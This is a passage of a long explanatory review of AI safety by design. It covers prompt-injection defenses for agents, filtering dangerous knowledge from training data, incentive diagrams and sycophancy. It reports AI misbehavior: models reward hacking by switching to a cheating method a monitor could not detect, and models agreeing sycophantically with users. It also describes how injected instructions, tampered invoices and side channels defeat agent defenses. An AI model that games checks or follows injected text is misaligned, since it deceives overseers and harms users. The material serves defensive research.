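The name can still affect the decision when the scores are combined. If the company gives a final model call the two scores and the original question about Maria Lopez, that call can turn the same scores into different decisions for different names. Ordinary code that adds the scores and invites everyone with at least 7 points can't do this. When splitting the question, a model that has seen the name might also write harder subquestions for some candidates, so the company should use the same subquestions for everyone. Even then, the project list may contain proxies for gender or ethnicity, and the scores can reflect them.

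### A test of decomposition from 2023

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether splitting a question into subquestions makes a model's written reasoning a better guide to how it reached its answer. The study compared ordinary chain of thought with two methods. In one, the model wrote and answered all the subquestions in a single context. In the other, it answered each subquestion in a separate context, and a final model call combined the answers.

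The researchers used 1,200 multiple-choice questions. To test for hidden influences, they added misleading features to the prompt, such as a wrong answer suggested by the user, and measured the change in accuracy. They also inserted mistakes into the model's written reasoning. If the final answer rarely changes when they do this, the model probably wasn't relying on that reasoning.

| Method | Accuracy | Change with misleading features | Answers that changed after inserted mistakes |
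|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | −11.3 points | 9.6% |
| Subquestions in one context | 85.6% | −16.0 points | 28.7% |
| Subquestions in separate contexts | 81.8% | −3.6 points | 33.6% |

Misleading features lowered the model's accuracy even further when it wrote subquestions and answered them all in one context. Answering each subquestion in a separate context removed most of the features' effect but also lowered accuracy by about four points. Some of the effect probably remained because the call that wrote the subquestions and the final call both included the original question. The experiment used the same base model as Claude 1.3, which is now several generations old, so the loss of accuracy may be different today.

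### Instructions hidden in data

Isolation has since become a defense for AI agents, which read emails, web pages and files and act on a user's behalf. In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in text that a model will read, so that the model follows them instead of doing what its user wants. For example, an attacker might send an email with instructions to forward private files.

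In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) compare prompt injection with an older attack on databases, in which text typed into a web form ran as a command. Programmers solved that problem by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of tokens, and natural language has no grammar that marks which is which. Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in data, but they can't prove that it always will. The alternative is to separate instructions from data outside the model.

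### One email task in CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this with two language models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that runs code. CaMeL builds on a design that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how the parts fit together. Suppose a user asks, "Summarize Dana's latest email and send the summary to Lee."

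1. The planner, a model that sees only the user's request and a description of the available tools, writes a short program: fetch the email, get a summary of it, send the summary to Lee.
2. The interpreter runs the program. It fetches the email and stores the text in a variable, which the planner never sees.
3. The reader, a model with no tools, receives the text and returns a summary.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with the people who may read it. The summary inherits the email's labels.
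5. Before sending the summary, the interpreter checks these labels against a policy. If Lee is not allowed to read Dana's email, it blocks the message.

If the email contains an instruction to forward private files, the reader may try to follow it, but the most it can do is write a bad summary. The program has no step that opens other files, and nothing in the email can add one.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent takes only actions that appear in a program written from the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can still influence which of the program's existing branches run and what values they use. For example, if the user had asked the agent to reply to whatever address the email gives, the attacker could choose the recipient. The planner's isolation would not prevent this, so CaMeL would depend on its labels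 and policies to block the message. Control-flow integrity follows from the design, but Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL has no formal proof that its labels work as intended.

### Labeling everything the planner has seen

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system whose planner chooses each action after seeing the result of the last. To make this safe, FIDES uses information-flow control, which labels data by secrecy or trust and blocks flows that the labels forbid. It keeps one label for the planner's whole context, meaning everything the planner has read so far. If Ann, Bo and Cy may read one document and Bo, Cy and Di may read another, only Bo and Cy may read anything the planner writes after seeing both. A single untrusted email makes the whole context untrusted, and FIDES then blocks consequential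 actions such as sending a message.

As *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes, a context label can quickly become too restrictive. An agent that reads one email might be unable to do anything important afterward. FIDES therefore puts a piece of data in a variable whenever showing it to the planner would make the label more restrictive. In the email task, the planner might see the date of Dana's email but not its text. Like CaMeL, FIDES has a separate model that can read the hidden text but has no tools.

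Sometimes the agent's next action depends on what an email says, as when the user asks it to create a calendar event if Dana wants a meeting. FIDES can restrict the reader's answer to yes or no and show only that answer to the planner. An attacker who controls the email can still choose the answer, but can't use it to pass further instructions to the planner.

Costa and colleagues prove that their tracking method can enforce explicit secrecy, which means that for any fixed sequence of actions, changing a secret does not change the data those actions write to public places. The property doesn't prevent someone from learning about the secret from which sequence the agent chose. The proof also assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

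### What a branch reveals

Suppose an agent's program sends the message "1" if the user's bank balance is above $10,000 and "0" otherwise. Both messages are constants that anyone may read, so a system that labels only data allows the program to send either one. But the recipient can use the message to tell whether the balance is above $10,000.

A tracker can catch this by also labeling the choice of branch, so that once a program has tested a secret, everything it does inside that branch counts as secret too. CaMeL has a strict mode that does this. But Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL raises a variable's label only if the program actually takes the branch that changes it. Suppose a program sets a public note to "high", changes it to "low" only if the balance is low, and then sends a message if the note still reads "high". When the balance is high, the program skips the step that would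 have labeled the note secret, so the message goes out, revealing that the balance is high. Computer scientists have known about this problem since the 1970s.

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents, the LLMbda calculus, that handles such cases. Its programs can extend, copy or clear a conversation with a model, and the language labels the conversation like any other data. If a step that depends on a secret would change a public conversation, the interpreter stops the run, though stopping can itself leak a little information.

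Their main theorem is a probabilistic version of noninterference, the property that changing a secret changes nothing at a protected output. It limits what an observer can learn from runs that stop early. Take the same program with two different secrets:

| Secret | Outputs "yes" | Outputs "no" | Never finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| B | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Adding up the larger of the two probabilities for each output gives 50% + 40% = 90%. The theorem guarantees that this total never exceeds 100%, which rules out a program that outputs "yes" 80% of the time with one secret and "no" 80% of the time with the other, since the total would be 160%. If both runs always finish, the two sets of probabilities must be identical. If either run might not finish, half the sum of the differences between the two sets (here 10 points) is at most the average chance of not finishing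 (here 20%).

The theorem covers every program in the language, including programs that a model writes while the agent is running. A computer has checked the proof. The theorem also accounts for endorsement, which lets a program deliberately mark untrusted data as trusted. Endorsing data can let an attacker influence an action, but it can't expose a secret.

### Agents that are supposed to reveal something

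Many useful agents can't satisfy noninterference, because their job is to reveal private information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that answers meeting requests by sending the user's calendar. Anyone who asks for a meeting learns something private. The user intended this, but noninterference would forbid it.

Dongol compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent. Both follow the same plan, and the same software checks their actions, but the reference agent never obeys instructions in the text it reads. The real agent is relatively secure if an attacker can't use it to learn anything about the user's data that they couldn't also learn from the reference agent. Suppose an email tricks the real agent into sending the user's calendar. This doesn't count as a leak, because the attacker could have got the calendar from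 the reference agent by asking for a meeting. If the email tricks the real agent into adding a password reset code, that counts as a leak, because the reference agent would never send one.

One of Dongol's theorems gives a simple way to meet this standard. When the agent first reads untrusted text, it permanently loses every tool that an injected instruction could use. Any plan is then relatively secure against an attacker who sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. The theorem assumes that each injected instruction triggers a single action and that secrets don't affect when the model obeys. The drawback is that the agent may lose tools it needs for its task.

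Relative security can be too weak as well as too demanding. Suppose the reference agent lets a stranger guess a secret number and answers "right" or "wrong". For any two possible secret numbers, some guess would get different answers, so the real agent still counts as relatively secure if an injection makes it send the number itself. The attacker then learns in one message what might otherwise have taken thousands of guesses. The definition also requires a plan that exists before the agent reads anything untrusted, and it doesn't cover attacks that make an agent do harm without leaking data.

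### Attacks blocked and tasks completed

Many of the evaluations use AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks with attacks hidden in the data. Narisetty and colleagues cite the original results for CaMeL, which completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and stopped every attack of the kind it was designed to stop. Later tests found a much larger drop in completed tasks. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with and without its policy checks, and compared it with Randori, an agent they wrote in the LLMbda calculus. The table shows their results with GPT-5.2, counting only runs that finished.

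| System | Tasks completed without attacks | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policy checks | 67% | 239 of 240 |
| CaMeL with policy checks | 38% | 231 of 231 |
| Randori | 75% | 430 of 432 |

With only 16 different tasks, the difference between 67% and 75% could easily be chance. But CaMeL's policy checks clearly made many tasks impossible. Banking is hard for these designs because users often ask the agent to act on something it reads, such as a bill. Costa and colleagues classified 44% of the banking tasks, compared with 5% of the office tasks, as ones where the right actions depend on data the agent has to read.

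Isolation alone stopped most of the attacks, because in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed an action that would never appear in a program for the user's task. Randori avoids some of CaMeL's losses by letting the planner endorse data before the agent reads anything untrusted. With another model, Qwen3.7-plus, Randori completed 75% of tasks with endorsement and 62.5% without it.

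FIDES shows a similar trade-off. In the 2025 tests with GPT-4o, an unprotected agent carried out 152 injected tasks, and FIDES carried out none. But FIDES completed 41% to 59% of ordinary tasks, depending on the type, while the unprotected agent completed 70% to 99%. Hiding data in variables limited this loss. On the chat tasks, FIDES completed 48%, compared with 20% for an agent that labeled its context but hid nothing.

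AgentDojo may make designs with a fixed plan look better than they are, since only 6 of its 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduced 60 tasks that all require such changes, and included helpful instructions in the data, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), a later benchmark paper, CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any model and let no attack through, the same result as an agent that does nothing. CaMeL needs policies written for each set of tools, so better policies might have helped.

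### Defenses trained into the model

Training a model to resist injections leaves it free to change its plan, but determined attackers can often defeat the training. Narisetty and colleagues describe a study in which Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defenses, most of which were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. By adapting their attacks to each defense, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against Meta SecAlign, a Llama model trained to follow the user and ignore instructions in data, they succeeded 96% of the time.

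Attackers also succeed more often when they can try repeatedly. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, on coding tasks. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Newer models do better. OpenAI reported in 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as a model it had released four months earlier.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested both kinds of defense on a small set of new attacks. The attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defense, 17.5% with SecAlign and 2.5% with CaMeL. All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases, so CaMeL may have failed only once. SecAlign is a separate model from the undefended one, so the equal rates don't show that its training had no effect. CaMeL completed only 27.5% of the tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a language model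 to find and remove injected instructions, let 7.5% of the attacks through and completed 90% of the tasks. A developer who can tolerate occasional failures might reasonably prefer PromptArmor, but its success depends on a model recognizing each attack.

Defenses outside the model have faced fewer attackers who adapt to them. Narisetty and colleagues tested one, Progent, which checks every action against fixed rules. It reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written to get around it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. Because they used one small model and one handwritten attack, they say the result is consistent with such defenses being harder to beat but doesn't prove it.

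### When protected agents work together

Isolation can fail when several protected agents cooperate, even if each agent follows its own rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent searches a database, another sends messages, and a coordinator gives them their tasks. All three ran CaMeL. The coordinator put a summary of the database results into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner read an instruction hidden in the database and added an action the user never asked for.

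The researchers fixed this by giving the agents separate channels for instructions and data, and by keeping the labels on the data as it moves between agents. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and never with the new design. The strongest models lost only a modest amount of task performance. Even with a 0.2% attack success rate, protecting each agent separately is not enough, because an attacker who knows about the gap can target it.

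### Wrong labels and harmful contents

All these designs depend on data being labeled correctly at the start. Most treat whatever the user types as trusted, but a user may paste in text from a web page. Narisetty and colleagues also warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. Labels can also get lost later. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL marked untrusted text as trusted when a program inserted it into a longer piece of text.

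An attacker can also do harm through an action that the user wanted. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that saves an invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday. If someone has changed the account number on the invoice, the agent pays the wrong person even though it follows the right plan. Their system stores the labels with the invoice, shows later planners only a description of the invoice, and refuses to use untrusted values in important actions. No attack succeeded on AgentDojo, but turning on the label checks reduced the share of tasks completed from 53% to 29%, because many legitimate tasks depend on outside data.

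The two attacks that got past Randori were of this kind. The user asked the agent to pay a bill whose contents the attacker had replaced. If Randori could not endorse the file, it would block this attack, but the agent couldn't pay genuine bills from files either. To tell a genuine bill from a fake one, the agent would need other information, such as a list of known account numbers.

The planner can also undermine the isolation. When a user asked an agent to follow a file's instructions exactly, CaMeL's planner wrote a program that could carry out whatever action the file named. With the policy checks off, the attacker could choose the actions even though the planner had never read the file.

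### Asking the user

When a policy blocks an action, the agent can ask the user to approve it, but users may not review these requests carefully. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic that users approve about 93% of its coding agent's permission requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate.

Kim and colleagues use labels to reduce the number of requests for approval. Their system tracks which files and websites a command reads, holds back any changes the command makes, and asks for approval only if the labels don't show that the result is safe. They compared it with a permissive sandbox (a restricted environment for running commands) that asked about every action it could not guarantee to be safe. The new system asked 5.8 times less often per completed office task and 22.5 times less often per completed programming task. However, its completion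 rate was 7.9 percentage points lower on office tasks and 9.7 points lower on programming tasks.

How much a user's approval covers also matters. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves sending a reply, but the approval lets the agent send one message with any content. An injected instruction can make the agent send private information first, which uses up the approval. If the approval covers only the exact text of the reply, the agent can't send anything else.

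### Timing, errors and omissions

Even exact approval can leak information through timing. In Dongol's example, an injected instruction tries to send a secret, and the system allows this only if the secret is identical to the approved reply. If it is, the reply goes out slightly early. An attacker can therefore learn whether the secret matches the reply by measuring when messages are sent, but not from the messages alone.

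The general problem is how to stop a program that handles confidential data from passing it to anyone else, which the computer scientist Butler Lampson called the confinement problem in 1973. He noted that a program could leak data through channels that nobody designed for communication, such as its effect on how busy the computer is. Costa and colleagues exclude timing and the size of network messages from their proof, and Dongol's proofs cover timing only as measured in steps of the agent's program. Error messages can also leak data. Some of Dongol's agents are secure only if an attacker can't see which requests the system refused.

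An agent can also reveal a secret by what it leaves unchanged. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) gave agents a shared document that mixed true and false private records and asked them to clean it up. The records an agent refused to delete showed which ones were true. Another attack presented a request for private information as ordinary teamwork, so the agent never recognized it as a privacy decision.

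The defense checks every attempt to write or share something, whether or not the agent thinks privacy is at stake. It reduced leaks in the teamwork attack from 52.2% to 0.5%, and in all the tests at most 3.3% of private items leaked. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best other defense. The agent can't skip the check or influence when it runs. But the system uses a separate language model to recognize reworded private facts by comparing the agent's output with the protected records, and only testing can show how often that model is right.

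## How does leaving knowledge out compare with training a model not to use it?

Isolation controls what a finished model receives. A developer can also control what the model learns in the first place, by leaving some subjects out of its training data. This matters most for knowledge that could help someone cause great harm, such as the parts of virology that bear on biological weapons. Researchers have tried three main ways of dealing with such knowledge:

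- Data filtering: delete documents on the subject before training, so the model never learns from them.
- Unlearning: train the finished model to lose the knowledge.
- Refusal training: leave the knowledge in place and train the model to decline questions about it.

Unlearning and refusal training use training to reduce misbehavior, while filtering leaves material out of the training data. A company that keeps its model's weights secret can also screen what users ask and what the model answers. These checks don't help once the company publishes the weights, because anyone can then train the model further. Researchers therefore test safeguards by fine-tuning a model on the missing subject and measuring how quickly the knowledge returns. They mostly use harmless subjects, such as medicine or general biology, as stand-ins for dangerous ones.

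### Deleting documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. One learned from the full dataset. For another, a program deleted every document containing at least two words from a list of technical terms, about 8% of the pre-training documents. A milder version used a small language model in the last stage of training to put back flagged documents that were not really about the subject. This second check took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

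The team measured knowledge with a public multiple-choice test on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On another version, which never showed the options side by side, the filtered models scored no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general knowledge or common sense.

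The researchers mainly compared filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard added after training that scrambles a model's activations when it processes text on the unwanted subject. Before any tampering, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on related scientific text. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training.

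They also fine-tuned the models on encyclopedia text unrelated to the subject. This quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge. Unrelated text can't teach a model the missing biology, so the models with circuit breaking must still have had that knowledge in their weights.

### Knowledge that training only hides

EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by one of the organizations behind the study, describes refusal training as suppressing knowledge rather than preventing it. *Exclusive Unlearning* (Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of suppression. Most unlearning methods need a list of things to forget, and no list covers every harmful request. The method in this paper keeps one subject, such as medicine, and tries to make the model forget everything else. The model writes varied text, and training flattens its predictions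 for that text until every possible next token is almost equally likely. To keep its medical knowledge, the model also trains normally on medical instructions during this process.

When the method was applied to four models with 1 to 7 billion weights, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) succeeded at most 0.3% of the time before any further fine-tuning. One set of jailbreaks succeeded against the original 7-billion-weight model 29% of the time. That rate was still 29% after preference training for refusals, and it was 42% after ordinary unlearning on harmful examples.

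The researchers then took a model that had undergone exclusive unlearning and fine-tuned it on 400 ordinary instructions, after which attacks succeeded about 40% of the time. They concluded that the harmful capabilities were "suppressed rather than fully erased". Fine-tuning also weakened the refusals of the four original models. After the team fine-tuned them on medical instructions alone, they gave unsafe answers to between 13% and 19% of harmful questions on one test, up from between 1% and 9%. These figures partly measure willingness to answer, so they can't be compared directly with scores on a knowledge test.

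### Deleting single tokens

If a document about farming contains one sentence about a virus, a filter that works on whole documents must delete or keep all of it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. A classifier labeled each token as medical or not. In one version, medical tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model was not trained to predict them. In the other, they replaced those tokens with a placeholder.

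Rathi and Radford measured how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. To match their largest model, an unfiltered model would need about 1/7,000 of the computing power used to train it when medical tokens were replaced, and about 1/30 when medical documents were filtered out. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored near chance.

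To measure resistance to relearning, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. They compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a model's activations on the unwanted subject toward a random direction. At the largest size, the model with medical tokens replaced needed 13 times as much text as the RMU model to reach that level. The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much, so the advantage of leaving knowledge out depends heavily on how well the filter works.

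Labeling errors reduce that advantage. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by deleting anything that might be medical, because a large model can learn most harmless subjects from the text that remains. But this makes the model somewhat worse at everything else.

Rathi and Radford found that a model can learn to refuse medical questions even when token replacement has kept it from learning medicine. After refusal training, this model declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it still answered ordinary ones. They suggest that it only has to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. The model trained on filtered documents did badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

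### Confining knowledge to parts that can be deleted

Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, lets a model learn the unwanted subject but tries to keep that knowledge in a few chosen weights. The developer deletes those weights after training. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking, or SGTM. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. In each layer they reserved 64 of 4,096 neurons and one of the 32 units that carry out attention. Training then treated three kinds of text differently:

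1. For articles labeled as biology, the whole model makes the prediction, but only the reserved weights change.
2. For a tenth of the other articles, the reserved weights are switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
3. For all remaining articles, training proceeds normally and can change any weight.

At the end, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. They then fine-tuned this model and several others on a mixture of biology and other text until each predicted biology articles as well as a model trained on everything.

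| Method | Fine-tuning steps needed |
|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 50 |
| Deleting biology articles | 325 |
| Also deleting medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 |
| SGTM | 350 |

SGTM took seven times as many steps to undo as RMU, and the same number as the stricter filter. But the stricter filter had also removed articles on medicine and chemistry, and SGTM preserved more of the knowledge in them. SGTM needed about 5% more computing power to reach the same general performance.

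When labels are wrong, SGTM can do better than filtering because of an effect called absorption. If a filter misses a biology article, the model learns from it. In SGTM, the model also trains normally on the missed article, but the reserved weights are active and already specialize in biology. Training on the article changes mostly those weights, so when the developer later deletes them, most of what the model learned from the article is removed.

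Shilov and colleagues measured this effect by removing Spanish from a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. In one run, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model whose training text included only 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, about 0.7% of the unlabeled text had leaked into the rest of the model. With a filter, the figure is 100% by definition. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, but all of these models are tiny by current standards.

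In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to models with up to 5 billion weights. They gave each sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity, its own removable module. A company could switch on the virology module for vaccine researchers and leave it off for everyone else. One training run closely matched the results of training a separate filtered model for each group of users. When only part of the sensitive text was labeled, the modular method removed the unwanted knowledge far better than filtering did.

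For text that the labels do catch, however, gradient routing gives a weaker guarantee than deletion. Changing a deleted document's contents can't change the trained weights, as long as the filter still deletes it. In SGTM, a labeled article changes the reserved weights, and those weights then affect how the model learns from unlabeled text. Roland and colleagues even let labeled text change the main network directly, half of the time in one experiment, because this improved the model's command of the subject when the module was on. Whether deleting the module removes the knowledge therefore has to be tested.

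### Training against the excluded text

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used the documents deleted by a filter to make the missing subject harder to relearn. They first removed the fifth of their training text with the most medical content. During pre-training on the rest, they paused every 50 steps to take one step that made the model worse at predicting the most medical of the deleted documents. The table shows how many tokens of medical papers each model then needed to match an unfiltered model at predicting such papers.

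| Method | 113 million weights | 1.03 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Token filtering | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| DETER | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

At the larger size, DETER needed about 20 times as much text as document filtering and did less damage to biology performance than token filtering. Its advantage was smaller on medical questions, where token filtering had caught up by the end of the fine-tuning. Labeling errors can do more harm with DETER than with ordinary filtering, because the model may train against a harmless document that the classifier wrongly flags.

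All these amounts are small in absolute terms. Two million tokens is about 0.01% of the largest model's pre-training data. These amounts differ from the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* partly because the two studies defined recovery differently. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models could answer questions about specific facts, while Glarou and Jaggi tested how well models predicted the text of medical papers. A model may get better at prediction by picking up vocabulary and style without learning many facts. Glarou and Jaggi also chose the fastest fine-tuning settings for each model. Ratios within one study are therefore more informative than comparisons of token counts across studies.

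### Why none of this proves absence

Deleting a document guarantees only that the model did not learn from that document. The developer wants to know that the model lacks the knowledge, which other documents may also contain. By the data-processing inequality, a model can't contain more information about a subject than its remaining training data does, but nobody can calculate how much information billions of documents contain about a subject. Differential privacy has a similar gap because it limits the influence of a single record, not of a fact that many records repeat.

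Filters also miss documents. According to Shilov and colleagues, the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* can catch 98% of the relevant documents, but then more than half of what it flags is harmless. At that rate, 20,000 out of a million relevant documents would still get through. Small amounts of text can matter. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from scattered phrases in English documents.

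A model may also infer things that were not in any of its training documents. Rathi and Radford point out that some text improves a model's ability in a subject without containing knowledge of that subject. A model that has learned general chemistry and biology might combine them to reach a conclusion the filter was supposed to exclude. Rathi and Radford also warn that much larger models might need only a few examples missed by the filter to learn the excluded material, which would reverse the trend they observed. The largest model in any of these filtering experiments had 6.9 billion weights.

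Finally, a user or a search tool can supply the missing text. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models questions along with passages containing the answers, and the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, so the two safeguards complement each other. However, no combination withstood both supplied text and fine-tuning. In some cases the added risk is limited, because a person who can find the passage can also read it without the model. A company that keeps its weights secret could even use this weakness by giving a filtered model access to a restricted library when the model works for trusted users.

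Low test scores can't close these gaps, because they cover only the questions and attacks that someone tried.

### Behavior that needs no special facts

Filtering seems to work less well for general tendencies than for knowledge. The conference version of *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) discusses earlier experiments in which developers removed toxic and other harmful text before training. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests, which require no precise knowledge.

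Gradient routing may help with some of these tendencies. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to reward hacking, in which a model earns high rewards in ways its developers did not intend. A model with 8 billion weights had to write code to solve arithmetic puzzles and write a test of its own answer. It could cheat in three ways, but a monitor could detect only one of them, which was replacing the test with one that always passes.

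When the researchers penalized the cheating that the monitor caught, the model stopped using that method and learned another one, which it used in about 26% of its attempts. A developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no cheating. With gradient routing, the researchers left the reward unchanged and used the monitor only to determine which examples could change the main weights and which could change only a removable part. After they deleted that part, almost no cheating of any kind remained, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles honestly than before training. When they deleted the same part from a model trained without routing, that model still cheated about 22% of the time.

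The undetected kinds of cheating never became common while the 8-billion-parameter model was trained with routing, so this experiment doesn't show whether routing could have removed them. In six toy tasks with a much smaller model, however, routing also suppressed kinds of cheating that the monitor couldn't detect.

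## Which misbehaviors can be ruled out by design, and which cannot?

The designs in the earlier sections all cut or limit a connection between two things an engineer can identify, such as an email and an agent's actions, or one patient's record and the trained weights. They suggest that a design can rule out a behavior only if someone can state it as a forbidden dependence or flow between variables the designer can identify. For example, a developer can delete documents about virology, but can't remove a model's tendency to cheat in the same way, because no document or input contains it.

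Taking away an ability also meets this criterion. An agent without a payment tool can't pay the wrong person, because nothing it writes can trigger a payment. Rudeness doesn't meet the criterion, because a model can be rude without using any insult on a blocked list, and there is no input that only rude answers depend on.

Meeting the criterion doesn't make a design practical, since the forbidden variable may also carry information that the system needs.

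### Drawing what a system can respond to

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) developed a way to find such dependencies before training a model. They draw a causal influence diagram, in which each point is a variable and each arrow means one variable directly affects another. One point is the system's decision, and another is its utility, the score it is trained to maximize. An arrow into the decision means the system sees that variable before it decides.

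In one hypothetical example, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades. Race affects which high school students attend, and the school affects their later grades. Gender affects neither. The model is given each applicant's gender and high school, and is scored on how accurately it predicts grades.

A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that every rule with the highest possible expected utility would sometimes decide differently if the variable changed. Everitt and colleagues prove that one can check for this in two steps:

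1. Delete every arrow into the decision from an input that adds no useful information once the system has its other inputs.
2. Look for a path of arrows from the variable to the decision. If none remains, the variable can't have a response incentive. If one remains, it has an incentive for at least some numerical relationships that fit the diagram.

The first step deletes the arrow from gender because gender doesn't help predict grades. A path from race through high school remains, so the model can have an incentive to respond to race even though race isn't one of its inputs.

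This connects the diagrams to counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues defined in 2017. A decision is counterfactually fair if the same person would have received it with a different protected attribute, after allowing for everything else that the attribute would have changed. In symbols,

Pr(D_a′ = d | x, a) = Pr(D = d | x, a),

where D is the actual decision about a person with attribute a and inputs x, and D_a′ is the decision that person would have received with attribute a′. Functional invariance is weaker because it holds the other inputs fixed. The bank's area rule is functionally invariant, but it is counterfactually unfair if some applicants would have lived elsewhere had they belonged to the other group. Everitt and colleagues prove that a protected attribute has a response incentive exactly when all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair.

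One suggestion is that the university stop giving the model each student's high school. There is then no path from race to the prediction, so if the diagram is right, race can't affect the prediction, whatever the model's weights. But the only remaining input is gender, which doesn't help predict grades here, so the model's best option is to predict the same grade for everyone. A real university would have other inputs, and each might carry information about race.

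Having no incentive is a weaker property than having no path. It means only that at least one optimal policy ignores gender. The model still receives gender as an input, so a badly trained model could still use it. Everitt and colleagues also note that the designer has to know the causal relationships, and that the diagrams can't show how strong an incentive is.

The diagrams can also reveal incentives to manipulate people. Suppose a system is rewarded for clicks, and the posts it shows can change a user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks. The system then has an incentive to change those opinions. The designer can remove this incentive by instead rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. The posts may still change the user's opinions as a side effect, but this no longer increases the system's reward.

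### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. A design that rules it out would keep the user's opinion from changing the model's answer to a factual question. A program could do this by removing the opinion before the model receives the question.

Removing opinions causes two problems in practice. Users express opinions in ordinary sentences, so the program would need a language model to find them, as with names in police reports. The opinion may also be what the user wants to discuss. If a doctor describes a patient and asks whether pneumonia is the right diagnosis, a model that never receives the doctor's diagnosis can't say what is wrong with it.

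Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, instead trained models at Google DeepMind to ignore the opinion. One version of their method, which Chua and colleagues had introduced earlier, works on the model's answers:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and save its answer.
2. Add a sentence in which the user favors a wrong option.
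3. Train the model to give its saved answer to the longer prompt.

The other version trains the model's activations on the longer prompt to match those on the original, over the ending that the two prompts share. The team tested both versions on a standard knowledge test, adding a user's wrong suggestion to each question. The table shows how often the models avoided the suggested answer.

| Model | Before training | Training on answers | Training on activations |
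|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
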